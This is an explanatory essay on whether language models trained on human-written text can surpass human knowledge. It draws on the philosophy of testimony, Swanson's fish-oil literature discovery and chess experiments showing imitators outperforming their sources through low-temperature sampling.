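# Whether models trained only on human testimony can exceed human knowledge, and what that changes for alignment

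## Testimony, experience and three meanings of "exceeding human knowledge"

In philosophy, testimony is what people say or write when someone else takes it as a source of belief. Most of what an educated adult believes about distant countries, past centuries or the inside of an atom rests on testimony. The rest comes from experience, which means observing, measuring, trying things and seeing what happens. A large language model, which is a computer program that produces text, starts out more dependent on testimony. It acquires most of its abilities from text that people have written, and the first and longest stage of its training uses almost nothing else. Philosophers have long asked whether a hearer can learn from speakers something that no speaker knew. The same question about language models matters in practice because several arguments about AI safety rest on an assumed answer.

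A strictly testimony-only model is trained only on human-written text, with no feedback from the world. The leading models of 2026 do not fit that description, because their developers start with text and then add other kinds of training, which differ in their sources of information.

### How developers train a current model

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers split a large collection of documents into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model guess each token from the ones before it. The model estimates P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁), the probability of the nth token given all the earlier ones (Gomes and Shyam, 2024, *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*). The penalty for each guess, called the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty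 is about 0.69 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the penalty, then does the same for the next batch of text. The Chinese company Moonshot used 15.5 trillion tokens for the model it described in *Kimi K2* (2025).

This stage produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but has had no further training. Its information comes from people. During this training, the correct prediction is whatever the author wrote, true or false, so a mistake that many people repeat becomes a likely continuation.

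Developers then usually fine-tune the base model on demonstrations, which pair a request with a good response. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) explains that, in the standard pipeline, this training still minimises cross-entropy, now against the words of the demonstration. The demonstrations are still testimony, but from a smaller and more carefully chosen group of writers.

The remaining stages use reinforcement learning, in which nobody shows the program what to do. It tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and has to discover which actions earn the most reward, as Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, explained in a lecture covered by NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*. Whether this counts as testimony or experience depends on who or what sets the reward.

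In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's responses and mark the one they prefer. People cannot read every attempt, so developers train a second model on their choices and use its scores as the reward. In the system card for its 2026 model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the jobs it gives to crowd workers. A preference carries less information than a paragraph, but it is still a person's opinion. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, call this kind of reward "prejudgement" because the rater decides whether an action is good without seeing its consequences. A model trained this way cannot get credit for a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate.

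In outcome training, the reward comes from a checked result, such as a won game, a passed test or a completed task. This requires a verifier, a procedure that checks an answer without trusting whoever gave it. Proof checkers and laboratory tests are both verifiers. AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind, is a clear example of outcome training. According to Silver and Sutton, it started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system. Whether a proof passes does not depend on what anyone thinks of it, though calling a proof checker "the world" stretches the phrase a little.

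*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents a whole pipeline of this sort. After text prediction, the team trained separate versions of its largest model for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. Each version acted in an environment such as a sandbox (an isolated computer for running programs), a search engine or a simulated user. A verifier scored the outcome, and training reinforced whatever had succeeded. The team then merged the versions into one model and added a last round of demonstrations, so the order of the stages is not fixed.

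Finally, developers connect the finished model to tools, so it can search the web, run code or query a database while it works on a request. These tools return information that may come from people (a web page) or from the world (the output of a program, a sensor reading), but it arrives after training has ended.

### Where testimony and experience overlap

The stages are harder to sort than the list suggests, starting with the text, because people write down things they did not make up, such as tide tables, temperatures, the results sections of scientific papers, and the output of programs. Collections of chess games include games between engines that no human could beat. Yudkowsky (2023) pointed out in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a news story records what happened on a particular day, which perhaps nobody was clever enough to predict.

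Such records still count as testimony because a model that reads Monday's temperature is relying on a person's report. It cannot look at the thermometer or ask for a reading that nobody took. Outcome training allows both kinds of check, within the limits of the environment, because the model makes an attempt and gets a result that bears on it. Recorded measurements can therefore teach a testimony-only model a great deal about the world, but only where somebody took them.

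Developers also train models on synthetic text, which is text written by models. About 10 trillion of the pre-training tokens behind *K2-Horizon* are synthetic. The team did not check most of them, either by comparing mathematical solutions with reference answers or by running the generated code. The team argues that each token is a separate lesson, so if a long solution contains the line 2+2=5, one token is wrong and thousands of others may still be sound. Even if this training method works, the unchecked text adds no new evidence about the world, because it only rearranges what earlier models had absorbed. But the same corpus also has questions about documents, such as which words occur exactly three times. A program computed the answers to these, so they are exact and don't rely on anyone's testimony.

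Results from outcome training can also end up in training text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a base model whose training data included records of its developers' own reinforcement learning runs. A later model that only predicts this text is imitating behaviour that feedback from an environment had already shaped. Whether a base model from 2026 is testimony-only therefore depends on what was in its training text, not just on whether it was trained by text prediction.

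Distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", raises the same issue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from the best existing models. If the teacher learned from outcomes, the student learns from that experience indirectly, through the teacher's outputs.

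Rewards have borderline cases too. In Silver and Sutton's example, an expert who reads a cake recipe and pronounces it good is prejudging, while a person who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty is measuring a consequence, even though the measurement is a human opinion. They remark in a footnote that "experience and human data are not exact opposites". Conversely, developers sometimes reward a model for matching an answer that human experts supplied. The model may find its own route to that answer, possibly a new one, but it gets no credit for being right where the expert was wrong.

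After training, a search result can correct a model's answer without changing the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers giving models access to databases of recent facts to keep answers current without repeating pre-training. Tool use changes the model only when developers make it part of training, as the K2 Team did with search.

### Best source, written record and human reach

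People who say that a model can or cannot exceed human knowledge may have very different bars in mind. The lowest is the best source, the ablest single author in the training data. A model can pass it through breadth alone. *Jeopardy!* is an American quiz show with questions on almost everything, and *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026) reports that a single free language model answered clues that aired after its training had ended, which rules out simple recall of those clues. Nearly every answer in such a quiz is in print somewhere, but no one author has them all. A model that collected enough of them would beat each of its sources without containing one new fact. (Researchers use the word transcendence when an imitator scores higher than every individual source of its data.)

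The written record is everything that anyone has written down. Going beyond it is trivial in one sense, since the product of two random twenty-digit numbers has probably never appeared in print, so the interesting cases are discoveries. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, an article in the online companion to the 2025 AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of Tycho Brahe, an astronomer who spent years recording the positions of the planets but never found the laws behind them. Johannes Kepler later found the elliptical pattern with the help of Brahe's data. In the article's thought experiment, a model trained only on texts up to 1601 has to predict the next position of Mars in Brahe's journal. Training would strengthen any internal machinery that worked out how Mars moves, whether or not Brahe understood it. If the model could then state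 the law, it would have gone beyond the written record after training on nothing else.

The weak step is the "if", because training a model to predict well favors finding the underlying law but doesn't guarantee it. Astronomers predicted planetary positions fairly well for centuries with the wrong theory, and a model could do the same. The article acknowledges in a note that models trained on orbital trajectories have failed to apply Newtonian mechanics.

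Human reach, the highest bar, is everything people could find out without the system's help. The usual example of exceeding it is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Silver and Sutton credit it with fundamentally new strategies that changed how people play both games. People had studied chess for centuries without finding those strategies, which suggests that AlphaZero exceeded human reach, but nobody can check whether another hundred years of human play would have turned them up. Evidence about human reach is nearly always indirect.

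Much of the dispute disappears once the three meanings are separated. Silver and Sutton write that imitating humans "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important subjects. They argue this because new theorems, technologies and breakthroughs lie outside existing human data, so their claim is about the written record and human reach. In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky explained that he was answering a different claim, that training on human text cannot make a system smarter than the text. He replies that predicting a writer can take more ability than being one. For example, someone inventing a nonsense word can pick anything, but a predictor has to work out which word that person will pick. The training objective therefore keeps rewarding improvement past the level of the best source. One could accept this and still agree with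 Silver and Sutton about breakthroughs.

The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "can". Yudkowsky's argument is about what the objective rewards, and he grants that a model will fail at some of those things, such as factoring the product of two large primes. One commenter objected that there was no reason to expect real architectures, with realistic amounts of data, to become such good predictors. That objection doesn't refute the argument about incentives, but it limits what anyone can infer from the argument about an actual model. Another reader thought the question had become academic by 2024, because developers were already adding synthetic data and human feedback. This is right as a description of commercial products but less convincing for safety, where it can matter a good deal which part of the training an ability came from.

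### Facts, skills and "knowledge"

A system can know a fact and lack the skill that goes with it. In the same 2023 comments, a user who tried to play chess with ChatGPT reported that it never worked out that its illegal moves were illegal, though once told, it could sometimes explain correctly why. By contrast, IBM's Deep Blue beat its own programmers at chess by considering possible continuations, roughly as they tried to do, but faster and more accurately. If Anyone Builds It uses this example to argue that a model could learn general habits of reasoning from people and then apply them with fewer mistakes. Such a model would outperform the people it learned from even before it told them anything new.

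From here on, "knowledge" means reliably giving correct answers, including performing a task correctly, unless a philosopher's stricter sense is named. Gomes and Shyam treat knowledge as justified true belief, and argue that a model can have it without direct contact with the things it describes. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Yildirim and Paul hold that models have only "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that support useful predictions, and lack the grounded understanding that people have.

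Even the looser sense needs care, because reliability depends on how the question is asked. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's explicit knowledge, which well-chosen prompts bring out quickly and reliably, from its implicit knowledge, which an algorithm with access to the model's probabilities could extract within a fixed computing budget. The gap between the two is likely to be widest for base models, which aren't trained to answer questions. A wrong answer from a base model is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

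The difference between testimony and experience raises three questions about safety. The first is whether people can still use their knowledge of human behaviour to predict what a system will do once it has learned from outcomes as well as human examples. The second is whether training a system to imitate people keeps it from doing harmful things that people would not do, even if it becomes more capable than they are. The third is how people overseeing a system can tell whether an answer is right when they could not have found it themselves.

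## Philosophical arguments on what a hearer can learn that no speaker knew

On the traditional "transmission view", a hearer can gain knowledge from a speaker's testimony only if the speaker has that knowledge. Graham and Bachman (2019), in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, compare believing someone who doesn't know to relying on a friend to pay your bar bill when the friend is as broke as you are. Another motive for the view is an analogy with memory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*. People can't remember today what they never knew, and testimony looks like memory spread over several people. Michael Dummett applied the requirement to chains of speakers, so that nobody later in the chain can know something unless the first person knew it.

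If the view is right, it limits one way a language model could learn. By believing what texts say, the model could learn only what somebody already knew. It could still know more than its best source by learning from many sources.

### Teachers who don't believe what they teach

The best-known challenge is Jennifer Lackey's case of the Creationist Teacher. Stella teaches fourth grade and believes, on faith, that evolutionary theory is false. She admits that the scientific evidence is against her and thinks a teacher should present what it supports. She therefore consults reliable books and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The pupils believe her, and it is hard to deny that they now know it. Stella doesn't know it, because knowing something requires believing it.

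An obvious reply is that Stella's books came from biologists who did know. Paul Faulkner concluded that the transmission view needs only a small repair, which is to require that somebody in the chain knows, though not necessarily the last speaker. Graham (2006), in *Can Testimony Generate Knowledge?*, also thought that Lackey's case left the orthodox view standing, and offered another case, Fossil, to answer this objection. A creationist teacher has learned to read fossils very well. On a field trip he finds one, works out that a long-extinct creature lived on that spot millions of years ago, and tells the children. No book mentions this fossil and the teacher doesn't believe his own conclusion, so the children are the first to know it, if anyone is.

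Tyler Burge answered that the knowledge existed all along but was dispersed. Other people know what such fossils show, the teacher can recognise one, and the chain as a whole contains what the children learn. Carter and Nickel, in *On Testimony and Transmission*, worried instead that the schoolteacher in Fossil is not a practising scientist. In their own case, three leading physicists follow a religion that conflicts with the existence of a certain particle. One of them detects it and writes a paper, the other two repeat the experiment and approve the paper for *Nature*, and Stella, who now teaches physics, presents the result to her class. None of the four believes that the particle exists, yet the students seem to learn that it does. Carter and Nickel doubt that Burge's collective knowledge explains anything here. Some scientific instruments report their readings in words, and people learn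 from them without insisting that the instrument knows.

Defenders can also deny that the pupils learn by testimony at all. Someone who has noticed that an animal behaves a certain way before the weather changes can learn from its behaviour that a change is coming. A hearer can treat a speaker's words in the same way, in which case the speaker's beliefs don't matter. Graham (2016), in *Testimonial Knowledge*, replies that the children in Fossil respond exactly as they would to a teacher who believed the lesson, so if children ever learn by depending on a teacher, they do so here. That seems right, but the dispute is now partly about what to call the result, since many of the defenders grant that the pupils end up knowing. Greco (2015), in *What is Transmission\*?*, keeps transmission, but only as a special case of testimony in which a knowing speaker relieves the hearer of the usual work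 of finding out.

These cases show less about language models than the phrase "testimony can generate knowledge" suggests. The teacher in Fossil had everything he needed for knowledge except the belief. The children accepted a conclusion that he had reached but did not believe, and they discovered nothing that he had missed.

A less famous case of Graham's, which Graham and Bachman also include, is closer to the situation of someone who reads many texts. Judy and Trudy are twins who work in a library. Susan sees Judy knock over a statue and tells her colleague Bill over the phone that Judy did it. Susan has never heard of Trudy and would have said "Judy" whichever twin it was, so she doesn't know that Judy did it. Bill does, because he can combine her statement with the fact that he was looking at Trudy when he heard the crash. A model trained on a large part of everything ever written has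 many opportunities to do the same, if it can bring the right two pieces of information together.

### Learning from statements

Lackey concluded from such cases that hearers learn from a speaker's statements, not her beliefs, so what matters is whether the statements are reliable. Lackey's most extreme example is Bertha, whose brain injury makes her lie about the wild animals she sees. A surgeon cannot repair the damage, so he secretly adds a second fault that makes her mistake deer for horses. When Bertha sees a deer, she believes it is a horse, lies, and reports a deer. Her neighbours can therefore learn about the local deer from her reports, even though she is both mistaken and insincere.

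This account suits text because a reader gets only statements. Perhaps nobody knows who compiled an old table of tides, whether a manual's author believed every line, or what, if anything, a committee believes. If reliable statements are enough, a model that learns from text loses nothing essential by lacking access to its authors' minds. By the same reasoning, people could learn from a model's statements, if those were reliable, without first deciding whether the model believes anything.

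Zimmerman (2008), in *Learning from Words*, a review of Lackey's book of the same name, accepts her Creationist Teacher example but thinks she gives too little weight to speakers' states of mind. If the pupils found out why their teacher, Stella, rejects what she taught them, some might come to share her faith, which suggests that their trust rested partly on assumptions about her beliefs. Speakers as conscientious as Stella are also rare. Far more often, people care about the truth when they form a belief but about something else when they speak, and a sensible listener allows for that. These points don't restore the rule that the speaker must know, but they do mean that a reader has to work out which authors had reason to flatter, sell or lie, and a testimony-only model has to do so from the text alone.

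### When every check is more testimony

Philosophers disagree about when a hearer is justified in believing a speaker. Reductionists, who trace their view to David Hume, say that the hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that those reasons must not ultimately rest on more testimony. Non-reductionists, from Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century to C. A. J. Coady in the twentieth, say that people may believe what they are told unless they have a reason to doubt it.

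Coady asked reductionists where the checking stops. If I confirm Alice's word by asking Bill, and Bill's by asking Carly, I either come back to Alice or go on forever. Lackey challenged non-reductionists with an imagined case in which visiting aliens drop a notebook in the street. It appears to say, in English, that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt this, but would be foolish to believe it.

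People escape the worst of this problem because they can sometimes check claims for themselves. Someone whose friend claims to have a new puppy can go and see it, and enough checks like this build a track record that doesn't depend on anyone's word. A model trained only on testimony can't make such checks. By a strict reductionist standard, it would have no justified beliefs about the world, however often it was right. If knowledge is understood more loosely as reliably correct answers, the practical question is whether a reader with only testimony can sort good testimony from bad. Laypeople choosing between rival experts face a milder version of this problem.

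One method is to reject reports that conflict with what the hearer already believes. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) gives the example of a report that it snowed in Miami Beach last July. Anyone with ordinary background beliefs would dismiss this, and a model trained on thousands of documents about Florida could do the same. But this method favors whatever most authors assumed, even if they were wrong. In 1400, it would have counted against a report that the Earth moves, because that conflicted with the astronomy of the time.

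Agreement between independent sources is more powerful, and a little algebra shows how much a reader can get from it. Suppose three almanacs answer the same long list of yes-or-no questions, their authors worked separately, and the reader has no answer key. Let pᵢ be the chance that almanac i is right on any question, and let aᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, which is 1 for an almanac that is always right and 0 for one that guesses. If their errors are independent, two almanacs agree with probability (1 + aᵢaⱼ)/2. Counting agreements therefore gives the reader the products a₁a₂, a₁a₃ and a₂a₃, and from these

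a₁² = (a₁a₂)(a₁a₃) / (a₂a₃),

with similar formulas for the other two. If the first almanac agrees with the second on 74% of the questions and with the third on 66%, and the second and third agree on 62%, their accuracies come out at 90%, 80% and 70%. The reader has found out which almanac to trust without checking a single fact.

The square root has two possible values, so agreement rates alone can't show whether the almanacs are mostly right or mostly wrong. Almanacs that were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree with one another exactly as often as almanacs that were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The reader therefore has to assume that authors are right more often than wrong. Reductionists think something close to this assumption has to be established, while non-reductionists think we may take it for granted. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives some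 grounds for it: people act on what others tell them and notice when it goes wrong, and honesty is usually less trouble than lying. A person can confirm this by experience, but a model has to start from the assumption or learn it from authors who report such experience.

Independence is the assumption more likely to fail. In another case that Graham discusses, officers planning a coup threaten every reporter in a small country, ordering them to report the president's death whether or not it happens. Only one reporter refuses. The president does die, so all the newspapers agree and all are correct. A passer-by who picks up the honest reporter's paper still doesn't know what happened, in Graham's view, because he could easily have picked up another. The newspapers' agreement adds no evidence, since it has a single cause. Web text has the same problem when many pages copy one mistake.

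Reported track records help a reader judge which speakers are reliable when the people reporting had no reason to coordinate. An astronomer's forecast of an eclipse and a farmer's diary entry about the sky going dark are both testimony, but the farmer wasn't writing to support the astronomer. The record contains many pairs like this, and a patient reader could use them to grade whole professions, though the reader can't order new tests.

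### Inferring what nobody wrote

In the cases so far, the hearer believed what somebody said. A reader can also combine two statements to infer a third that nobody has stated. The transmission view allows this, because it limits only what hearers can know by taking someone's word, not what they can work out afterwards. This route is more important for language models, and one real case shows what it can and cannot achieve.

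In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, compared two bodies of medical research. One was about Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers close up. A few of its articles reported that patients' blood was unusually thick and, according to *EpiphaNet*, that their red blood cells were less flexible. The other reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. Swanson combined these findings and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. Neither body of research cited the other, and he found no earlier article that made the connection. He called such findings "undiscovered public knowledge".

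The inference is suggestive but not valid. Thick blood might be a result of Raynaud's rather than a cause, the effect of the oil might be too small to matter, or the oil might do harm in some other way. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, said they were trying to point out links worth investigating, not to prove them. In one of their later examples, existing studies suggested that the drug indomethacin might protect against Alzheimer's disease, while an indirect chain through other articles suggested that it might make patients' thinking worse. Reading alone could not determine which effect would be stronger.

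A trial could test whether fish oil helps people with Raynaud's phenomenon. Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah ran one with 32 patients, as Swanson (1989) reported in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*. They published their full results in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). Patients took twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, without knowing which. The researchers then cooled the patients' hands and timed how long blood flow in a finger took to stop. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes to 46.5 minutes after six weeks.

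The trial supplied information the articles lacked. It measured the net result of everything fish oil does in a patient's body, including effects nobody had thought to write about, and the size of the benefit at a particular dose. It also found that the oil helped people with primary Raynaud's, which occurs on its own, but not those with the secondary form, which accompanies another disease. Nothing in the chain from A to B to C pointed to that difference. Even the sentence Swanson quoted from the trial's first summary, a year earlier, referred to patients with Raynaud's in general.

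The trial was small, and its p-values for the main comparisons, 0.04 and 0.05, are close to the usual cut-off. It also didn't test Swanson's reasoning. The researchers said they ran it because fish oil improves the way blood vessels respond to a shortage of blood, so their result supports the link from A to C but doesn't show whether thinner blood contributed much to the effect.

Written premises imply a great many links, which is another reason not to make too much of the success. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes an attempt to have a computer list everything indirectly connected to Raynaud's. Fish oil ranked 1,025th by the number of shared intermediate terms and 1,512th by a more refined measure. Swanson had not searched this way, and a reader who understood the articles would surely rank the candidates better than a program that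 counted terms. But a reader who can't run trials still has only a list of candidates, and somebody has to decide which ones justify a trial with 32 patients lasting several months.

In Swanson's next example, from 1988, he inferred from eleven indirect connections that a lack of magnesium might play a part in migraine. According to Swanson and Smalheiser, more than a dozen research groups later reported supporting results. But in a 1973 paper, a German doctor had already described stopping migraine attacks with magnesium injections. *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* reports that other articles cited that paper only twice in the next fifteen years. So part of the apparent discovery was already in print, but almost nobody had read it. Swanson and Smalheiser specified that they studied the state of the public record, not what individuals knew. Similarly, when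 a language model produces a result that experts have never heard of, it may have inferred the result or read it in a single obscure article.

### Where reading runs out

A reader with enough computation could in principle derive any consequence of written premises, including those no one has derived before. The axioms of ordinary mathematics, for example, have been in print for about a century, so a model trained only on testimony needs no further evidence to prove a new theorem from them. Some derivations, however, would take longer than the age of the universe. Deriving consequences also differs from coming up with new premises, a step called abduction that Tom Zahavy argues language models cannot take.

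A fact that left no trace in the record is out of reach for a different reason, and more computation doesn't help. By Bayes' rule, the odds on a hypothesis after reading a text are the odds beforehand multiplied by

P(text | hypothesis true) / P(text | hypothesis false).

If people would have written exactly the same things either way, this ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. For example, no reader, however intelligent, could work out which way a coin fell in an empty room in 1601. Most scientific questions lie between the theorem and the coin. The written record shifts the odds a little, and a better reader can recover more of that shift, but learning more than the record supports requires a new observation.

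Some facts that people act on every day are missing from the written record. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe the early days of a type of carbon dioxide laser. Scientists who built one from the published circuit diagrams put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser didn't work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down just above the electrode, which kept the connecting wire short, and their laser worked. They could do this without understanding why the length of the wire mattered, and written explanations came later. The text of those years would have given a model the diagrams but not the habit. The model might still have worked out the answer from the electrical theory in textbooks, so a reader may be able to infer a fact that the text doesn't state.

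### The octopus, the library and the apocalypse

Some critics think this concedes too much to a system that has only seen words. *Climbing towards NLU*, a 2020 paper by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, makes the case with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, chat by telegraph through an underwater cable, which a very clever octopus taps. The octopus has never seen anything they talk about, but it learns which replies tend to follow which messages. It then cuts the cable and takes the place of one of the islanders. It can keep up small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it cannot give a useful answer. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they take to be the relation between words and what speakers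 intend to communicate by them.

However, the octopus has no contact with bears or sticks and also has very little text, and the story doesn't separate these two handicaps. Published writing is full of advice about bears, and an octopus that had overheard all of it could pass some on. If the cable carried nothing relevant, the octopus's failure is only another case of a fact leaving no trace in the text. A defender of the story can answer that people who read about bears have at least handled sticks, and that this contact gives the rest of their reading its meaning. That may be so, though Gomes and Shyam would deny that knowledge depends on such contact.

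Malfatti (2019), in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, argues that understanding a theory is largely the ability to draw the right inferences from it and apply it to new cases, and that a person can do this without believing the theory. To predict what a model can do, one can test it for these abilities. If it passes, the octopus argument may still show that its words lack meaning in Bender and Koller's sense, but it gives no reason to expect wrong answers.

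The psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that a language model is a "cultural technology", like writing, the printing press or the library. It is very good at passing on what people have found out, but it doesn't find things out itself. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), by Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik, sets out this contrast. In one of their experiments, children, adults and models had to choose something to draw a circle with when no compass was available. The options included a ruler, which belongs with compasses, and a teapot, which has a round base. Children and adults usually chose the teapot. The models of the time did so less reliably, although they were good at saying which objects belong together.

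That result is about models that developers have long since replaced, and the written record fully describes the shape of a teapot. Swanson's work is a better test of the view, because he used a library database, which is clearly a cultural technology, to reach a hypothesis that was not in it. Gopnik could fairly reply that Swanson did the innovating and the database only stored the articles. Swanson and Smalheiser would have agreed in 1996, when they wrote that recognising a meaningful connection took a high level of expertise and designed their software to help a human expert. So the disagreement is about whether training on text can produce that kind of recognition, which is a question for experiments. The fish-oil trial fits the other half of Gopnik's view well, that finding out the truth means acting on the world and seeing what happens.

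The most recent objection, from Collins and Thorne, comes from the sociology of knowledge. They argue that new science begins in conversation among small groups of experts, that models read only what gets written down later, and that models therefore seem to get smarter when people have simply written more. Their evidence is a set of variations on the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant hoping to win a car picks one of three doors. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat, and switching to the remaining door raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds. In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version with glass doors, and it recommended switching even though the contestant could see the car. Later models got this right, which Collins and Thorne attribute to online discussion of Fraser's example or to corrections by developers.

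To test the idea, they wrote a new version in April 2025 in which survivors of an apocalypse play the game. All 20 models they tried recommended switching. All ten people who gave usable answers considered that a survivor might prefer the goat.

The striking contrast doesn't show a failure of reasoning, because the puzzle never says what the contestant wants, and switching is correct for anyone who still wants the car. Collins and Thorne received replies from fourteen people and set aside four as unsuitable. Two of the remaining ten wrongly put the odds at fifty-fifty. The explanation is also hard to test with a published puzzle. Collins and Thorne expect models to handle it within a year or two and will attribute that success to human writing, while someone impressed by the models will attribute it to better reasoning. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a new puzzle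 for each new model.

Collins and Thorne had already tried one such puzzle. Collins kept the doors solid but had the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. They write that how it did so "remains a puzzle". Though only one example, it counts against their broader claim that models fail as soon as a question is new. They also think machines may well contribute to research in sciences where everyone agrees on the rules and progress consists of solving set problems. Mathematics seems to qualify, since its rules are written down and a proof either follows them or doesn't.

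## Proofs and small experiments on imitators that outperform their sources

It is hard to tell whether a model trained on the web outperforms the people who wrote it, because nobody can score all of those people. A few research groups have built small versions of the problem in which the sources are easy to score. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) did this with chess players and proved when an imitator can and cannot outperform its sources.

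They imagine k experts who answer the same kinds of questions. Given a question x, expert i gives the answer y with probability fᵢ(y|x). Each answer earns a reward r(x, y), and R(f) is the average reward that f earns on a set of test questions. Each training example pairs a question with the answer of one expert, picked at random. A model f̂ trained on those examples achieves transcendence if

R(f̂) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ),

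which means that it scores higher on average than the best expert. Because the definition compares averages, a model can transcend and still lose on each separate topic to whoever knows that topic best.

### Why a perfect imitator is only average

Proposition 1 is negative. With unlimited data and the freedom to learn any function, a model that minimises cross-entropy ends up reproducing the average of the experts' probabilities, f̂ = (f₁ + … + fₖ)/k. The reward of an average is the average of the rewards, so

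R(f̂) = (R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ))/k ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ).

If three experts get 80%, 60% and 40% of the questions right, a perfect imitator of all three gets 60%, because it behaves as if it picked one of them at random for each question.

This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's argument that predicting a writer can take more ability than being one. The proposition limits how well a perfect imitator's answers score, but not what it must work out to imitate perfectly. A model that perfectly predicted strong and weak chess players would need to be able to find the strong moves, but it would still play the weak ones as often as the players do.

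To do better, the program has to pick its answers differently. Normally it draws each token at random, following the model's probabilities. A setting called the temperature, τ, adjusts those probabilities by raising each one to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, while a temperature near zero makes the program give the most probable answer almost every time.

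Suppose that in some chess position the players in the training data choose the best move 40% of the time, and the other 60% is spread evenly over six errors. Sampling at a temperature of 0.25 raises each probability to the fourth power, so the best move gets a weight of 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 and each error gets 0.1⁴ = 0.0001. The best move's share is now 0.0256/0.0262, or about 98%. The model now plays this position far better than the people it copied, without having learned anything new.

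(Zhang and colleagues write the formula with exponentials of the probabilities, which gives different numbers at intermediate temperatures. The two versions agree as τ approaches zero, and the propositions depend only on that limit.)

According to Proposition 2, a low enough temperature produces transcendence exactly when always giving the most probable answer would beat the best expert. The next two propositions describe cases where it would.

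Proposition 3 needs only one expert, who knows every answer but sometimes responds at random. Say there are ten possible answers and the expert responds at random 90% of the time. The right answer then comes up 19% of the time and each wrong one 9%. The expert's most common answer to each question is therefore right, even though 81% of the responses are wrong.

Proposition 4 covers a group of specialists who each know one field perfectly and guess in all the others. With five specialists and ten possible answers to each question, the right answer makes up 28% of their combined answers on average, and each wrong one makes up 8%. A model that always gives the most common answer is therefore right in every field, although each specialist is right only 28% of the time when tested equally on all five.

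In both propositions the mistakes are random. If instead one tempting error attracts 40% of the players, while 30% find the best move and three other errors get 10% each, a temperature of 0.25 raises the probability of the tempting error to about 75% and lowers that of the best move from 30% to 24%. Lowering the temperature amplifies the most common answer, even when that answer is wrong.

### Chess

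Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on three models, each with 50 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which is tiny by current standards. The training text came from about a billion human games on the chess site Lichess, written out as lists of moves. It didn't include board positions, the rules or the players' ratings. The first model's data excluded players rated above 1000, the second's excluded those above 1300 and the third's excluded those above 1500.

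Each model then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish on its lower settings, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500, though the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for the first. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent should score about 93% of the available game points. The third model did not outperform the best players in its data.

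The ratings are indirect, because the team rated Stockfish by having it play other bots on Lichess and then rated the models by having them play Stockfish. An error of about fifty points wouldn't matter much to a gain of 450, but it would matter more to the second model's gain of about 200.

To see where the improvement came from, the team used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move in 100 of the first model's games. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average chance from 37.8% to just under 40%. The lower temperature made little difference in most positions, but in some it added more than five percentage points. This fits the idea that weak players mostly choose reasonable moves but blunder at key moments, each in a different way.

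Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that random mistakes may roughly account for the difference between a player rated 1000 and one rated 1500, but not for the difference between 1500 and 2000. They found that players' moves in common positions varied less as the rating cap rose. But most positions after about the sixteenth move occur only once in the data, so they could not measure variety in much of the middle of the game.

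Their explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the result and have only three models to support it. The first two models also reached nearly the same rating despite their different caps. Perhaps a network this small that isn't given the board position can't get much beyond 1500 on any human data. Training a larger network with the same caps would help distinguish the two explanations.

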